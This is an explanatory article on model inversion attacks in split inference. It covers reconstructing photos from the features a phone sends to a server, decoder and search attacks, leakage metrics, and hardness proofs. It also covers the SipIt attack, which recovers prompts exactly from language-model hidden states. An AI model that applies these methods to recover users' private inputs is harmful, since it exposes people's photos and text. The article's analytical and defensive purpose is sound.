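# Model inversion attacks and the separability of intermediate representations

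## What is a model inversion attack, and what are separable features?

A model inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct a neural network's inputs, or the data that trained it, from what an attacker can observe of the network. A neural network turns an input such as a photograph into an answer through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three things an attacker can work backwards from: the network's parameters, its outputs, and the lists of numbers it computes in between, which are called intermediate representations or features.

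Suppose a phone has to recognise the face in a photo, but the network that does this is too demanding to run on the phone. The phone runs the first few layers and sends the features they produce to a company's server, which runs the remaining layers and sends back a name. The photo never leaves the phone, but how much of it can someone with access to the server rebuild from the features?

This arrangement is called split inference, or collaborative inference. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) was the first systematic study of its privacy. The paper lists the practical reasons for splitting a model: small devices have little computing power, storage and battery, and sending every raw input to the cloud uses bandwidth. Features often take up more room than the input itself, however, so much of the engineering goes into compressing them to save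 bandwidth (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026, *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*). People often describe split inference as privacy-preserving because the raw input stays on the device, but inversion attacks put that description in doubt.

The phone applies its layers, h, to the input x to compute the features z = h(x). The server applies the remaining layers, g, to compute g(z), a score for each possible class. The whole network is f = g∘h, which means "first h, then g". The last layer on the phone, whose output is sent to the server, is called the cut layer. A small colour photo of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and z is another list, longer or shorter depending on where the network is cut.

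The attacker in this setting usually follows the rules. The server receives z, computes the answer correctly and does not tamper with the phone, but its operator later uses z to carry out the attack. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* that ordinary transport encryption does not prevent this, because it protects the features only in transit and the server has to read them to compute the answer.

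### One person's photo, or the look of a class

Two different aims share the name "model inversion", and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

The phone example is a case of input reconstruction, which means recovering one particular input from its features. The attacker always has z, and He and colleagues distinguish three settings by what else the attacker has. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the structure and weights of h, which is realistic when the system's owner has downloaded a published model. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the weights but can feed inputs into the system and observe the resulting features. In the query-free setting, the attacker cannot query the system either and must first train a substitute for h. *MixCon* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which brought separability into the discussion, assumes the attacker has both the features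 and all the weights, in order to estimate an upper limit on what could leak.

In class reconstruction, the attacker instead wants to know what the training examples of one class look like, for instance the face of one person whose photos helped to train a face recogniser. The attacker has the label of that class and the trained model f, either its weights or just the ability to query it, but no features sent by a victim. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, trace this line of work to a 2014 attack on a model for dosing the drug warfarin, where the researchers inferred a patient's genetic markers from the model and the patient's less sensitive attributes. Against modern image networks, the attacker generally also uses an image generator trained on a public collection of other people's faces, which keeps the search for a reconstruction among images that look like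 faces.

Model inversion seldom produces a copy of a training photo. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a systematic review of attempts to reconstruct training data, that some researchers don't consider inversion true data reconstruction because it recovers only a representative sample for each class. That would be a mild leak for a class such as "cat", but when the class is a single person, the representative sample is that person's face.

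Results for one aim need not carry over to the other. He and colleagues give two reasons why recovering an input at prediction time differs from recovering training data: the weights do not depend on the new input, and the new input need not resemble the training data. In an untrained network with random weights, the early layers may preserve nearly the whole image, so input reconstruction can work very well, but class reconstruction fails because the weights contain nothing learned from data. The reverse can happen in a trained network whose h maps every photo of the same person to exactly the same z. The features then identify the person but not the pose, the lighting or the background, so the particular photo cannot be recovered, though the weights may still contain enough information to reconstruct the person's face. A defence that stops one attack could therefore have no effect on the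 other, or even make it more effective.

*Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inversion at prediction time from three related attacks, because what the attacker sees and can manipulate is different in each. Membership inference only tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. Gradient inversion uses the gradients, the weight-update signals that participants exchange while they train a model together. The third attack targets split learning, where the two halves of the network exchange features and gradients during training, which gives a dishonest server opportunities it lacks when it only makes predictions.

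### Searching for the input, or training a decoder

There are two basic ways to get from z back to x. The first is a search. The attacker looks for a candidate image s whose features match the observed ones, by solving

x̂ = the s that minimises L(h(s), z) + α·R(s).

L measures the mismatch between the candidate's features and the transmitted features, for example as a squared distance. R penalizes images that look unnatural, and α sets how much that penalty counts. The attacker starts from noise or a blank image. Each step computes h(s), measures the mismatch, uses backpropagation to find how each pixel should change to reduce the total, and changes the pixels slightly. The attacker repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Training a network uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) developed this method with a natural-image penalty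 in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* to learn what image networks keep and discard, and attackers later adopted it.

The penalty is there because more than one image usually matches the features. For example, if a photo has two pixels with values (9, 1) and the phone sends only their sum, z = 10, then (9, 1), (5, 5) and (2, 8) all match exactly. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Here it selects (5, 5), which is a poor reconstruction of the photo even though it matches the features. An attacker therefore cannot conclude from a mismatch of zero that the attack has worked. He et al. advise a larger α when more layers run on the phone, because the features then determine less of the image and the attacker has to rely more on general knowledge of what pictures look like.

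The second way is to train a decoder, a network that maps features back to inputs. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) did this, again to study representations. The attacker collects images of a similar kind to the victim's, passes each image x_j through h to obtain its features, and trains a decoder D to minimize the sum of ‖D(h(x_j)) − x_j‖². The attacker then passes the victim's z through D once to get a reconstruction. This requires a way to obtain pairs of images and features, but not the weights of h.

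In the two-pixel example, suppose that among the attacker's own images with sum 10, half are (9, 1) and half are (8, 2). Training on squared error pushes the decoder towards the average of the attacker's images consistent with z, so it outputs (8.5, 1.5). This is much closer to the truth than (5, 5), and the improvement comes entirely from the attacker's data, since both methods use the same z. Averaging also explains why decoders trained this way tend to produce blurred pictures. If the victim's photo is unlike anything in the attacker's collection, the decoder will output an image that is typical of the collection but wrong.

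A search has to start again for every photo, whereas a decoder takes effort once, in gathering data and training, and then needs very little computation to use. An attacker can also combine the two methods by searching among the outputs of an image generator instead of among raw pixels. The generator then serves as R far better than a smoothness rule can. Class reconstruction mostly uses this kind of search, but there is no z to match, so the attacker looks for an image that f assigns to the chosen class with high confidence.

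A claim that some features are "hard to invert" applies only to an attacker with a particular method, amount of data and amount of time. Failing to find a decoder that inverts the features does not show that none exists.

### Scoring a reconstruction

For input reconstruction there is an original to compare with, at least for the researcher who runs the test. The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. In the two-pixel example the search scores 16 and the decoder 0.25. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale:

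PSNR = 10·log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255. An MSE of 100 corresponds to about 28 decibels and an MSE of 1,000 to about 18. The two scores carry the same information for a single image and run in opposite directions, which makes them easy to misread side by side.

Pixel errors can mislead because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel may sharply increase the MSE, although a person would see no difference. SSIM, a score of structural similarity, therefore compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two images. Its original scale runs from −1 to 1, but some researchers, including Li and colleagues, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so SSIM values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scale. Perceptual measures feed both images into a separate trained network and compare the features it computes. Li and colleagues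 use one called PSIM, which is 1 minus a perceptual distance, so higher values mean the images are more similar. LPIPS, another common measure, is the distance itself, so lower values mean the images are more similar.

Reconstructions of faces can also be judged by whether they identify the person. Hoefler and colleagues score this separately, using a face-recognition network to measure how similar the reconstruction is to the original, and testing whether the reconstruction retrieves the right person from a gallery of photos. They treat visual and biometric leakage as distinct because the two need not vary together; a machine can still recognise a face in a smeared image, for example.

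A class reconstruction has no single original to compare it with, so it is usually scored by attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the attacked class. This measures whether reconstructions are recognisable as members of the class, but does not show whether the attack has recovered any particular training photo.

Every score so far depends on the attack that produced the reconstruction. Conditional entropy, H(X|Z), instead measures the uncertainty about the input X that remains once the features Z are known, regardless of the attack. Researchers cannot compute it exactly for real images, so they use estimates and bounds.

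| Measure | What it looks at | More leakage means |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | Squared pixel differences | Lower |
| PSNR | The same error on a logarithmic scale | Higher |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure | Higher |
| PSIM | Similarity of the two images to a separate network | Higher |
| LPIPS | Distance between the two images for a separate network | Lower |
| Face similarity and retrieval | Whether the person is identifiable | Higher |
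| Attack accuracy | Whether a class reconstruction passes for the attacked class | Higher |
| Conditional entropy | Uncertainty about the input that remains | Lower |

Wen and colleagues found no consensus in the field on which measures are right. Averages can also mislead, because a defence that protects the typical photo can leave a few almost fully exposed. Li and colleagues sensibly report the best-recovered image alongside the mean for each score.

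### Three meanings of separation

Features are points in a space, usually with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and "separable" can mean several things about how those points are arranged.

Pairwise separation is the distance between the features of two inputs, whatever their classes. Li and colleagues build two numbers on it. The first is the smallest distance between any two of the n inputs:

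δ_h = min ‖h(x_i) − h(x_j)‖ over all pairs i ≠ j.

The second is the largest distance within a chosen set S of pairs, those that the designer of the network wants to keep close:

Δ_H = max ‖h(x_i) − h(x_j)‖ over the pairs (i, j) in S.

Li and colleagues link δ_h to accuracy, since a network cannot distinguish inputs with identical features, and they link Δ_H to invertibility. Both quantities are extremes, so a single pair of near-duplicate photos can determine δ_h for a set of 10,000 inputs, which contains almost 50 million pairs. In their image experiments, they use the same name for a third quantity, the mean pairwise distance.

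Between-class separation is the distance between the average features of different classes. If μ_A and μ_B are the averages for classes A and B, the separation is ‖μ_A − μ_B‖.

Within-class spread is the mean squared distance of a class's features from their own average. Liu and colleagues write it R_c² for a class c with N_c examples:

R_c² = (1/N_c) · Σ ‖z_i − μ_c‖², summed over the examples of the class.

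Four points in a plane are enough to show that these can vary independently. Classes A and B have two points each, and S pairs the first point of A with the first point of B, and the second point of A with the second point of B.

| Arrangement | Class A | Class B | δ_h | Δ_H | Between-class separation | R_c² of each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, −2), (0, 2) | (3, −2), (3, 2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
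| Move B up by 4 | (0, −2), (0, 2) | (3, 2), (3, 6) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Stretch both classes | (0, −5), (0, 5) | (3, −5), (3, 5) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Turn B by 90 degrees | (0, −2), (0, 2) | (1, 0), (5, 0) | 2.24 | 5.39 | 3 | 4 |

Moving B upwards increases the distance between the class averages without changing the distance between the closest pair. Stretching the classes increases only the spread. Rotating B in place changes neither the averages nor the spread, but it brings the closest pair nearer together and increases the largest distance in S. The two versions of pairwise separation can therefore change in opposite directions. These measures are not fully independent, because if a class with two or more examples has no spread, its points coincide and δ_h is zero.

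One identity connects the three. The average squared distance between a point of A and a point of B equals

‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + R_A² + R_B².

At the start the sum is 9 + 4 + 4 = 17, and after the stretch it is 9 + 25 + 25 = 59, although the class averages have not moved. A training method that pulls inputs from different classes together can do so by moving the class averages closer, tightening each class, or both. These may affect the privacy of one photo very differently, because tightening a class erases differences between its members, while moving two classes closer need not.

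Scale also matters, because multiplying every feature by ten multiplies every distance by ten without adding information about the input. Distances can be compared between networks only after the features are normalised. Li and colleagues do this by rescaling each feature vector to length 1.

The claim to test comes from Li and colleagues, who proposed in 2020 that inputs are easier to recover from their features when pairs of features are farther apart, and hard to recover when the features lie close together or overlap. They also proposed that a consistency loss, a training term that pulls the features of chosen pairs of inputs together, can reduce the separation enough to hinder inversion while the network keeps nearly all its accuracy.

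## Why would inputs whose features lie further apart be easier to recover?

Li and colleagues offer the link between pairwise separation and input reconstruction as an intuition, and support it with a result on worst-case computational hardness, which is a separate matter. A simpler argument is geometric. The further apart the features of two photos are, the larger the error in the features must be to confuse one photo with the other.

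### The ε/m bound

Suppose there is a number m > 0 such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ m·‖x − x′‖.

With m = 0.1, for example, two inputs that differ by 1 have features that differ by at least 0.1. Suppose also that the attacker's copy of the features is off by at most ε, because of noise or rounding. If the attacker finds an input x̂ whose features equal that copy exactly, then h(x̂) is within ε of h(x), and the inequality gives

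‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/m.

If no input's features match the copy exactly, the attacker picks the input whose features are closest to it. The true input's features are within ε of the copy, so the chosen input's features must be too. They are therefore within 2ε of h(x), and the bound becomes 2ε/m. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (2023) expresses the same relation by describing 1/m as the largest factor by which inverting the network can magnify an error.

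In the network h(x) = (x₁, 0.1x₂), the input (3, 5) has features (3, 0.5). An error of ε = 0.01 in the first feature makes the attacker read x₁ as 3.01 instead of 3. The same error in the second feature turns 0.5 into 0.51, which the attacker divides by 0.1 to get 5.1 instead of 5. So the attacker recovers x₁ to within 0.01 but x₂ only to within 0.1. Here m = 0.1 and ε/m = 0.1, which matches the error in x₂ but overestimates the error in x₁, because m describes the direction that the network preserves worst.

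The shrinkage can build up over many layers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) studied networks that are invertible in exact arithmetic. One example repeats a block that multiplies x₂ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Each block can be undone by subtracting and dividing. But after eight blocks, a change of 1 in x₂ moves the output by only 0.00000001. That is less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near the output's value, so rounding erases the change.

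In many networks m is zero. A common operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a single ReLU unit gives the same output for −1 and −2. Two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together lose nothing. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves more generally that a ReLU layer has a positive m if, for every input, the weights of the active units together span all input directions. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot meet that condition. Even when m is zero, information is lost only in certain directions. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) shows this with the Jacobian J, the table of how much each feature changes when each input number changes slightly. Input changes that J maps to zero do not affect the features, to first order, so an attacker cannot reconstruct those components, but the others remain recoverable.

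The bound supports only half of the claim. It guarantees that an attacker can in principle recover the input accurately when m is large, but it doesn't show that recovery is hard when m is small.

### Weak gradients in squeezed directions

The second argument is about the attacker's search. An attacker who adjusts a candidate s to reduce the mismatch ‖h(s) − z‖² follows the gradient

2Jᵀ(h(s) − z).

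The network's squeezing affects this expression twice, first by making the mismatch small and then by making Jᵀ shrink it further on the way back to the pixels.

In the example, suppose the candidate is off by 1 in both coordinates. The mismatch in the features is (1, 0.1), and the gradient is (2, 0.02). The network shrinks x₂ by a factor of ten, which makes the gradient for x₂ a hundred times smaller than the gradient for x₁. If each step subtracts a quarter of the gradient, the error in x₁ halves every step, while the error in x₂ falls by 0.5% per step and takes about 138 steps to halve. An attacker who stops after 50 steps has an almost perfect x₁ and a poor x₂, even though the features determine both exactly.

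An attacker can get around this weakness of plain gradient descent. Some optimisers rescale each direction to compensate, and a decoder can learn to multiply the second feature by ten. In *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022) trained a small inversion module for each block of layers instead of searching through the whole network at once. They adjusted each new module to work with those already trained, since small errors could otherwise grow from layer to layer. They recovered images from features more than 40 layers deep without real training data. Noise is a more serious obstacle, because no method can recover a difference that is too small to distinguish from the noise.

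### Shrinking every distance by ten

Rescaling all the features changes every distance but not the information they carry, so closeness alone does not protect the input. If a phone multiplied its features by 0.1, the attacker could multiply them by ten to recover the originals. Rescaling doesn't hinder the gradient search either, because the gradient becomes a hundred times smaller in every direction and a step size a hundred times larger cancels that. The difficulty in the two-coordinate example came from squeezing one direction more than the other.

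The distance between features therefore matters only relative to something fixed, such as the amount of noise, the numerical precision or the length of the feature vector.

Noise is the easiest case to make precise. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each feature. Fisher information measures how strongly the noisy features respond to small changes in the input, and here it equals

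JᵀJ/σ².

If the features and the noise both shrink by a factor of ten, the input is no easier or harder to recover. For h(x) = (x₁, 0.1x₂) and σ = 0.01, the Fisher information is 10,000 for x₁ and 100 for x₂. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the mean squared error of an unbiased attacker, one whose guesses are right on average over the noise, is at least the reciprocal of these values, 0.0001 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂. Taking square roots gives typical errors of at least 0.01 and 0.1. These are the same figures as before, but here they are lower bounds on the attacker's error, whereas ε/m was an upper bound.

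Maeng and colleagues average the matrix's diagonal and use the reciprocal of that average as a lower bound on the mean squared error. In the example, this bound is about 0.0002, while the true error for an unbiased attacker is at least 0.005. The bound is valid but loose because the best-preserved direction dominates the average. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) tested the bound on a small network in split inference, and the unbiased attack's error never fell below it.

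Most real attackers are biased, because they use knowledge of what photos look like. Maeng and colleagues cover them by adding a term for prior knowledge:

average squared error ≥ 1 / (average Fisher information + prior information).

In one test, the input is 784 random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the prior term is 1/0.05² = 400. If the features carried no information, the bound would be 1/400 = 0.0025, which equals the error of an attacker who ignores the features and guesses the average.

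Ordinary split inference adds no noise, so ε comes only from rounding. If that error is around 0.0000001, m has to fall to about 0.00001 before ε/m reaches even 0.01. Under the ε/m argument, a moderate reduction in distance should therefore give almost no protection against an attacker who has the exact features and all the weights, as in Li and colleagues' tests. If bringing features closer together hinders such an attack, the reason must be that the search gets harder or that the network has erased part of the input.

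Li and colleagues normalise the features to length 1, which rules out shrinking distances by multiplying everything by 0.1, but features can still be moved a hundred times closer together without losing information. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1 and are 1.41 apart. Adding a third coordinate of 100 to each and rescaling to length 1 reduces the distance to 0.014. An attacker who knows about the extra coordinate can divide by it and multiply by 100 to get the original vectors back. The smaller distance therefore protects the input only if noise or rounding is large enough to obscure the difference between the vectors.

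### Separated training points can still hide an input

Li and colleagues link accuracy to δ_h, the smallest feature distance among n given inputs. This also differs from m, which covers all possible inputs and compares feature distance with input distance. A large m implies a large δ_h if the inputs themselves are not close together, but a large δ_h does not imply a large m.

Suppose the training inputs are (0, 3), (1, 7) and (2, 1), and the network keeps only the first coordinate. The features are 0, 1 and 2, so they are well separated, with δ_h = 1. But m = 0, because (1, 7) and (1, −50) have the same feature. An attacker who knows that the input is one of the three training points can tell which one, even if the feature is off by 0.4. For a new input, the same attacker learns x₁ but nothing about x₂. Wide gaps between training features therefore make it easier to identify an input from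 a known list, but they don't ensure that an attacker can reconstruct a new one.

Behrmann and colleagues found a similar gap in a real network. Glow is an image generator made of invertible blocks. They took a version trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, and ran images forwards through it and then backwards. The average error for CIFAR-10 images was 0.00006. Reconstruction failed completely, with infinite error, for all images of random noise, 37% of images of textures and 25% of images of places. A second generator, Residual Flow, is designed to limit how much distances can shrink. It never failed like this, although its error on CIFAR-10 images was larger, at 0.029.

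Good reconstruction of familiar images therefore doesn't guarantee that m is large over all inputs. But an attacker who wants photographs may not care about failing to reconstruct random noise. The relevant m is the one over the inputs the attacker considers possible, which can be far larger than the m over all inputs.

### Language models keep every prompt distinct

Text is an extreme case because there are only finitely many possible inputs. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a feature vector, called a hidden state, for every token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. This kind of separation is between pairs of prompts and does not refer to classes.

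The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The proof has three steps:

1. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their last states is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
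2. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states, which rules out "zero everywhere". Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution then have probability zero of making the prompts collide.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training for any finite number of steps therefore leaves the probability of a collision at zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them at once.

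The proof assumes real-valued weights, step sizes between 0 and 1, a limited prompt length and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Someone could also deliberately create a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. A more important limitation for privacy is that the theorem guarantees a nonzero distance between states but no minimum distance, so two states could differ only in the thirtieth decimal place and still satisfy it.

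So the size of the gaps has to be measured. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and compared the internal states for every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found none in any model or layer. In Phi-4-mini, the smallest distance was 0.014 at the first layer, 1.3 halfway through and 9.0 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

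In another test, 10,000 prompts began with different random text and all ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but the prompts still produced distinct states. In Mistral-7B, the smallest distance between any two final-layer states was 3.5. Image classifiers may behave differently, since their training can make the representations of inputs in the same class more similar.

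*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) measured the gaps in the Llama-3 and Qwen model families and found that the raw distances grow with depth mainly because the vectors get longer. Divided by the average vector length, the gaps stayed roughly stable from layer to layer. The rescaling objection therefore applies to these models, and the growing raw distances do not show that deeper layers are easier to invert.

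Von Strauss also tested how much the states can be rounded before two of them coincide. A perturbation can make two states coincide only if it moves at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounding each number in the states to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. He also estimated how far the state moves per changed token, which is the text counterpart of m. Among the pairs with the least movement per token, this estimate fell as prompts got longer.

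Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an attack called SipIt, which needs the weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. SipIt tries tokens in the first position until the computed state matches the observed one, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. It uses a gradient to choose which tokens to try first. If the error in the observed states is smaller than half the smallest gap between the candidate tokens' states, the nearest candidate is still the right token, so SipIt recovers the text exactly. For a photo, an error in the features can leave an error of up to about ε/m in the reconstruction.

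On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2, a small model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method, recovered nothing from the same states. The distances between states were identical for all three methods, so the difference in success came entirely from the method.

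Separation may also affect how fast the attack runs. For prompts of 100 tokens, SipIt took 107 seconds on random tokens, 129 on Wikipedia text and 146 on text from the model's training data. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that random sequences have more dispersed states and therefore give stronger gradients. This fits the gradient argument, but it is a hypothesis, and the times varied widely within each group of 50 prompts. SipIt recovered every prompt perfectly in all three groups.

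In split inference the server needs the states at every position to run the remaining layers, so it has what SipIt requires. An attacker who gets only the last token's state is in a much weaker position. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this one vector identifies the whole prompt, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token texts from the last state of small language models. The decoders recovered 5.0% to 5.5% of the tokens, depending on the type of model. They recovered 4.7% from untrained models with random weights, although Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also applies to randomly initialised transformers. When Badger had trained the model to preserve its input, the same procedure recovered 34% to 77% of the tokens, so the decoders can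 recover much more text when the state is trained to hold it. A better decoder might recover more from the ordinary models, but so far an attacker can get very little of the text from their last states, even though every prompt produces a different one.

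## What has been proved about the difficulty of inverting a network?

The geometric argument describes when features determine the input, but not how long an attacker needs to compute it. Li and colleagues base their proposal on two theorems about computation. The first is that training succeeds if the features of different inputs are far enough apart and the network is wide enough, which they use to connect pairwise separation with utility. The second is that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm inverts every two-layer network. They use this to argue that input reconstruction can be infeasible.

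### Separated features and training accuracy

The first theorem comes from *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018). It applies to a ReLU network with L layers and random starting weights, trained on n inputs of length 1 that are all at least δ apart. Suppose the number of units in each layer is at least d, the number of outputs, times a certain polynomial in n, L and 1/δ. Then, with high probability, gradient descent reaches the lowest possible training error (a global minimum). In a classification task, the network gets every training example right.

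Every training example contributes a term to the gradient. If two examples have nearly the same features but need opposite corrections, their terms can cancel, and training can stall while the error is still large. Keeping the examples apart prevents this. The number of training steps in the theorem grows with 1/δ², where δ is the smallest distance between two examples, so halving δ quadruples the number of steps.

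In the original theorem, δ is the distance between inputs. Li and colleagues replace it with δ_h, the smallest distance between features. This works if the phone's layers h are fixed before the server's layers g are trained on the features. If both halves train together, the features change while g is learning, so no single δ_h describes them.

The theorem covers only training accuracy, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues state that they do not explicitly cover test data. It holds even if the labels are random, in which case a wide enough network would learn them perfectly but do no better than chance on new photos. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their polynomials are very large and may not apply to networks of practical size.

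A small δ_h also doesn't imply poor accuracy. Suppose h maps every photo of Ann to one point and every photo of Ben to another. Then δ_h is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, but g only has to separate two points. Perfect training accuracy is impossible only when inputs with different labels have identical features. The theorem therefore gives a sufficient condition for learning, but doesn't show that pulling features together must reduce accuracy.

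### Turning a logic problem into a network

In the second theorem, an attacker knows all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network and receives a target vector z. The attacker must find an input whose features are close to z. Li and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always do this unless NP = RP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. RP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly, with a limited chance of missing a solution that exists. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

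The proof is a reduction, a recipe for translating one problem into another. It starts from 3-SAT, a problem about variables that can be true or false. A formula consists of clauses such as

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃),

which means "X₁ is true, or X₂ is true, or X₃ is false". The question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. In MAX-3SAT, the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Random guessing satisfies 7/8 of them on average, because only one of the eight combinations of three truth values makes a clause fail. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that are fully satisfiable from formulas where no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. Li and colleagues use a version in which each variable appears in at most B clauses. The known hardness proof for that version is randomised, which is why their theorem refers to RP.

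The translation gives the network one input number xᵢ for each variable. The value 1 stands for false and −1 for true. Each clause becomes one neuron. For the clause above, the weights are (1, 1, −1) and the bias is −2, so the neuron computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2).

If X₁ is false and X₂ and X₃ are true, the input is (1, −1, −1). The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The clause is satisfied because X₂ is true. If X₂ is false as well, the input is (1, 1, −1). The sum is then 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1, and the clause fails. In general, the output is 0 if at least one part of the clause holds and 1 if none does. The target for every clause neuron is 0, so an input of −1s and 1s meets all of these targets exactly when it satisfies the whole formula.

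An attacker could set every input to 0, and each clause neuron would then compute ReLU(−2) = 0 and match its target, whatever the formula. To prevent this, the first layer also computes ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) for each variable, and the second layer adds them to get |xᵢ|. The target vector has a 0 for each clause and a 1 for each |xᵢ|.

One such output per variable isn't enough when the attacker only has to match the target approximately. Setting xᵢ to 0 would miss one target by 1, but it might remove the error from many clauses. Li and colleagues therefore include 100B² copies of each |xᵢ| output, so that moving xᵢ away from −1 and 1 adds more error than it could remove.

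Hardness is simpler to prove for exact inversion. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, had already proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input produces a given output exactly. Their proof uses a two-layer network for inputs restricted to −1 and 1, and a four-layer network for real-valued inputs. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, enforce the restriction to −1 and 1 by limiting every input to the range from −1 to 1 and adding one output that sums the inputs' absolute values. The target for that output is n, the number of variables, which is reachable only if every input is −1 or 1.

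### Completeness, soundness and rounding

The proof must show that the network can reach its targets when the formula is satisfiable and cannot reach them when the formula is far from satisfiable.

The first part, called completeness, is easy. A satisfying assignment gives a list of −1s and 1s that makes every clause neuron output 0 and every |xᵢ| output 1, so the features equal the target exactly.

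The second part is soundness. Suppose that no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. Then any input made of −1s and 1s leaves nearly one clause in eight unsatisfied, and each unsatisfied clause adds 1 to the squared error. The attacker may also try values such as 0.9 or −1.3, which do not correspond to an assignment, and the proof handles these by rounding.

Let Δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of −1 and 1, and round every xᵢ to that value. If a clause fails after rounding, its neuron outputs 1. Before rounding, the output was smaller by at most the sum of the three Δᵢ involved. Straying by Δᵢ can therefore save at most 2Δᵢ in squared error on each clause that contains the variable, and at most 2BΔᵢ over all of them. The copies meanwhile add 100B²Δᵢ². The net saving is at most

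2BΔᵢ − 100B²Δᵢ² ≤ 0.01.

With n variables, the attacker can reduce the squared error by at most 0.01n. There are at least n/3 clauses, since every variable appears in a clause and each clause contains at most three. If nearly one in eight clauses fails, the failures add about n/24, or 0.04n, to the squared error. A squared error of about 0.03n therefore remains whatever the attacker tries.

A fast inversion algorithm would therefore give a fast way to distinguish the two kinds of formula. One would translate the formula, run the algorithm and check how close its answer comes to the target. The check works even if the algorithm is only guaranteed to succeed on reachable targets, which matters for split inference because the features there always come from a real input.

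### An error of two parts in a billion

The theorem rules out a constant-factor approximation, but the constant is tiny. The target contains 100B²n ones, so its length is 10B√n. The unavoidable error's length is about √(0.03n). The ratio of the error to the target is therefore about 1/(58B), and Li and colleagues put the constant at 1/(60B). Their rounding step needs B to be at least 10 million, so the constant is at most about 0.0000000017.

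So the theorem shows only that it is hard to match the features to within about two parts in a billion. In the constructed network, a much looser match is trivial. Any list of −1s and 1s hits all the copied targets, though it may be entirely wrong about the truth values, and even if every clause failed, the error would be at most 0.002% of the target's length.

Matching the features and recovering the input are therefore different problems. Recovering the input exactly is at least as hard as the problem in the theorem, because the exact input reproduces the features exactly. But an attacker who only wants a recognisable photo can accept small pixel errors, which may change the features by far more than two parts in a billion. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast attack that produces such a photo.

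### The exponential bound after October 2026

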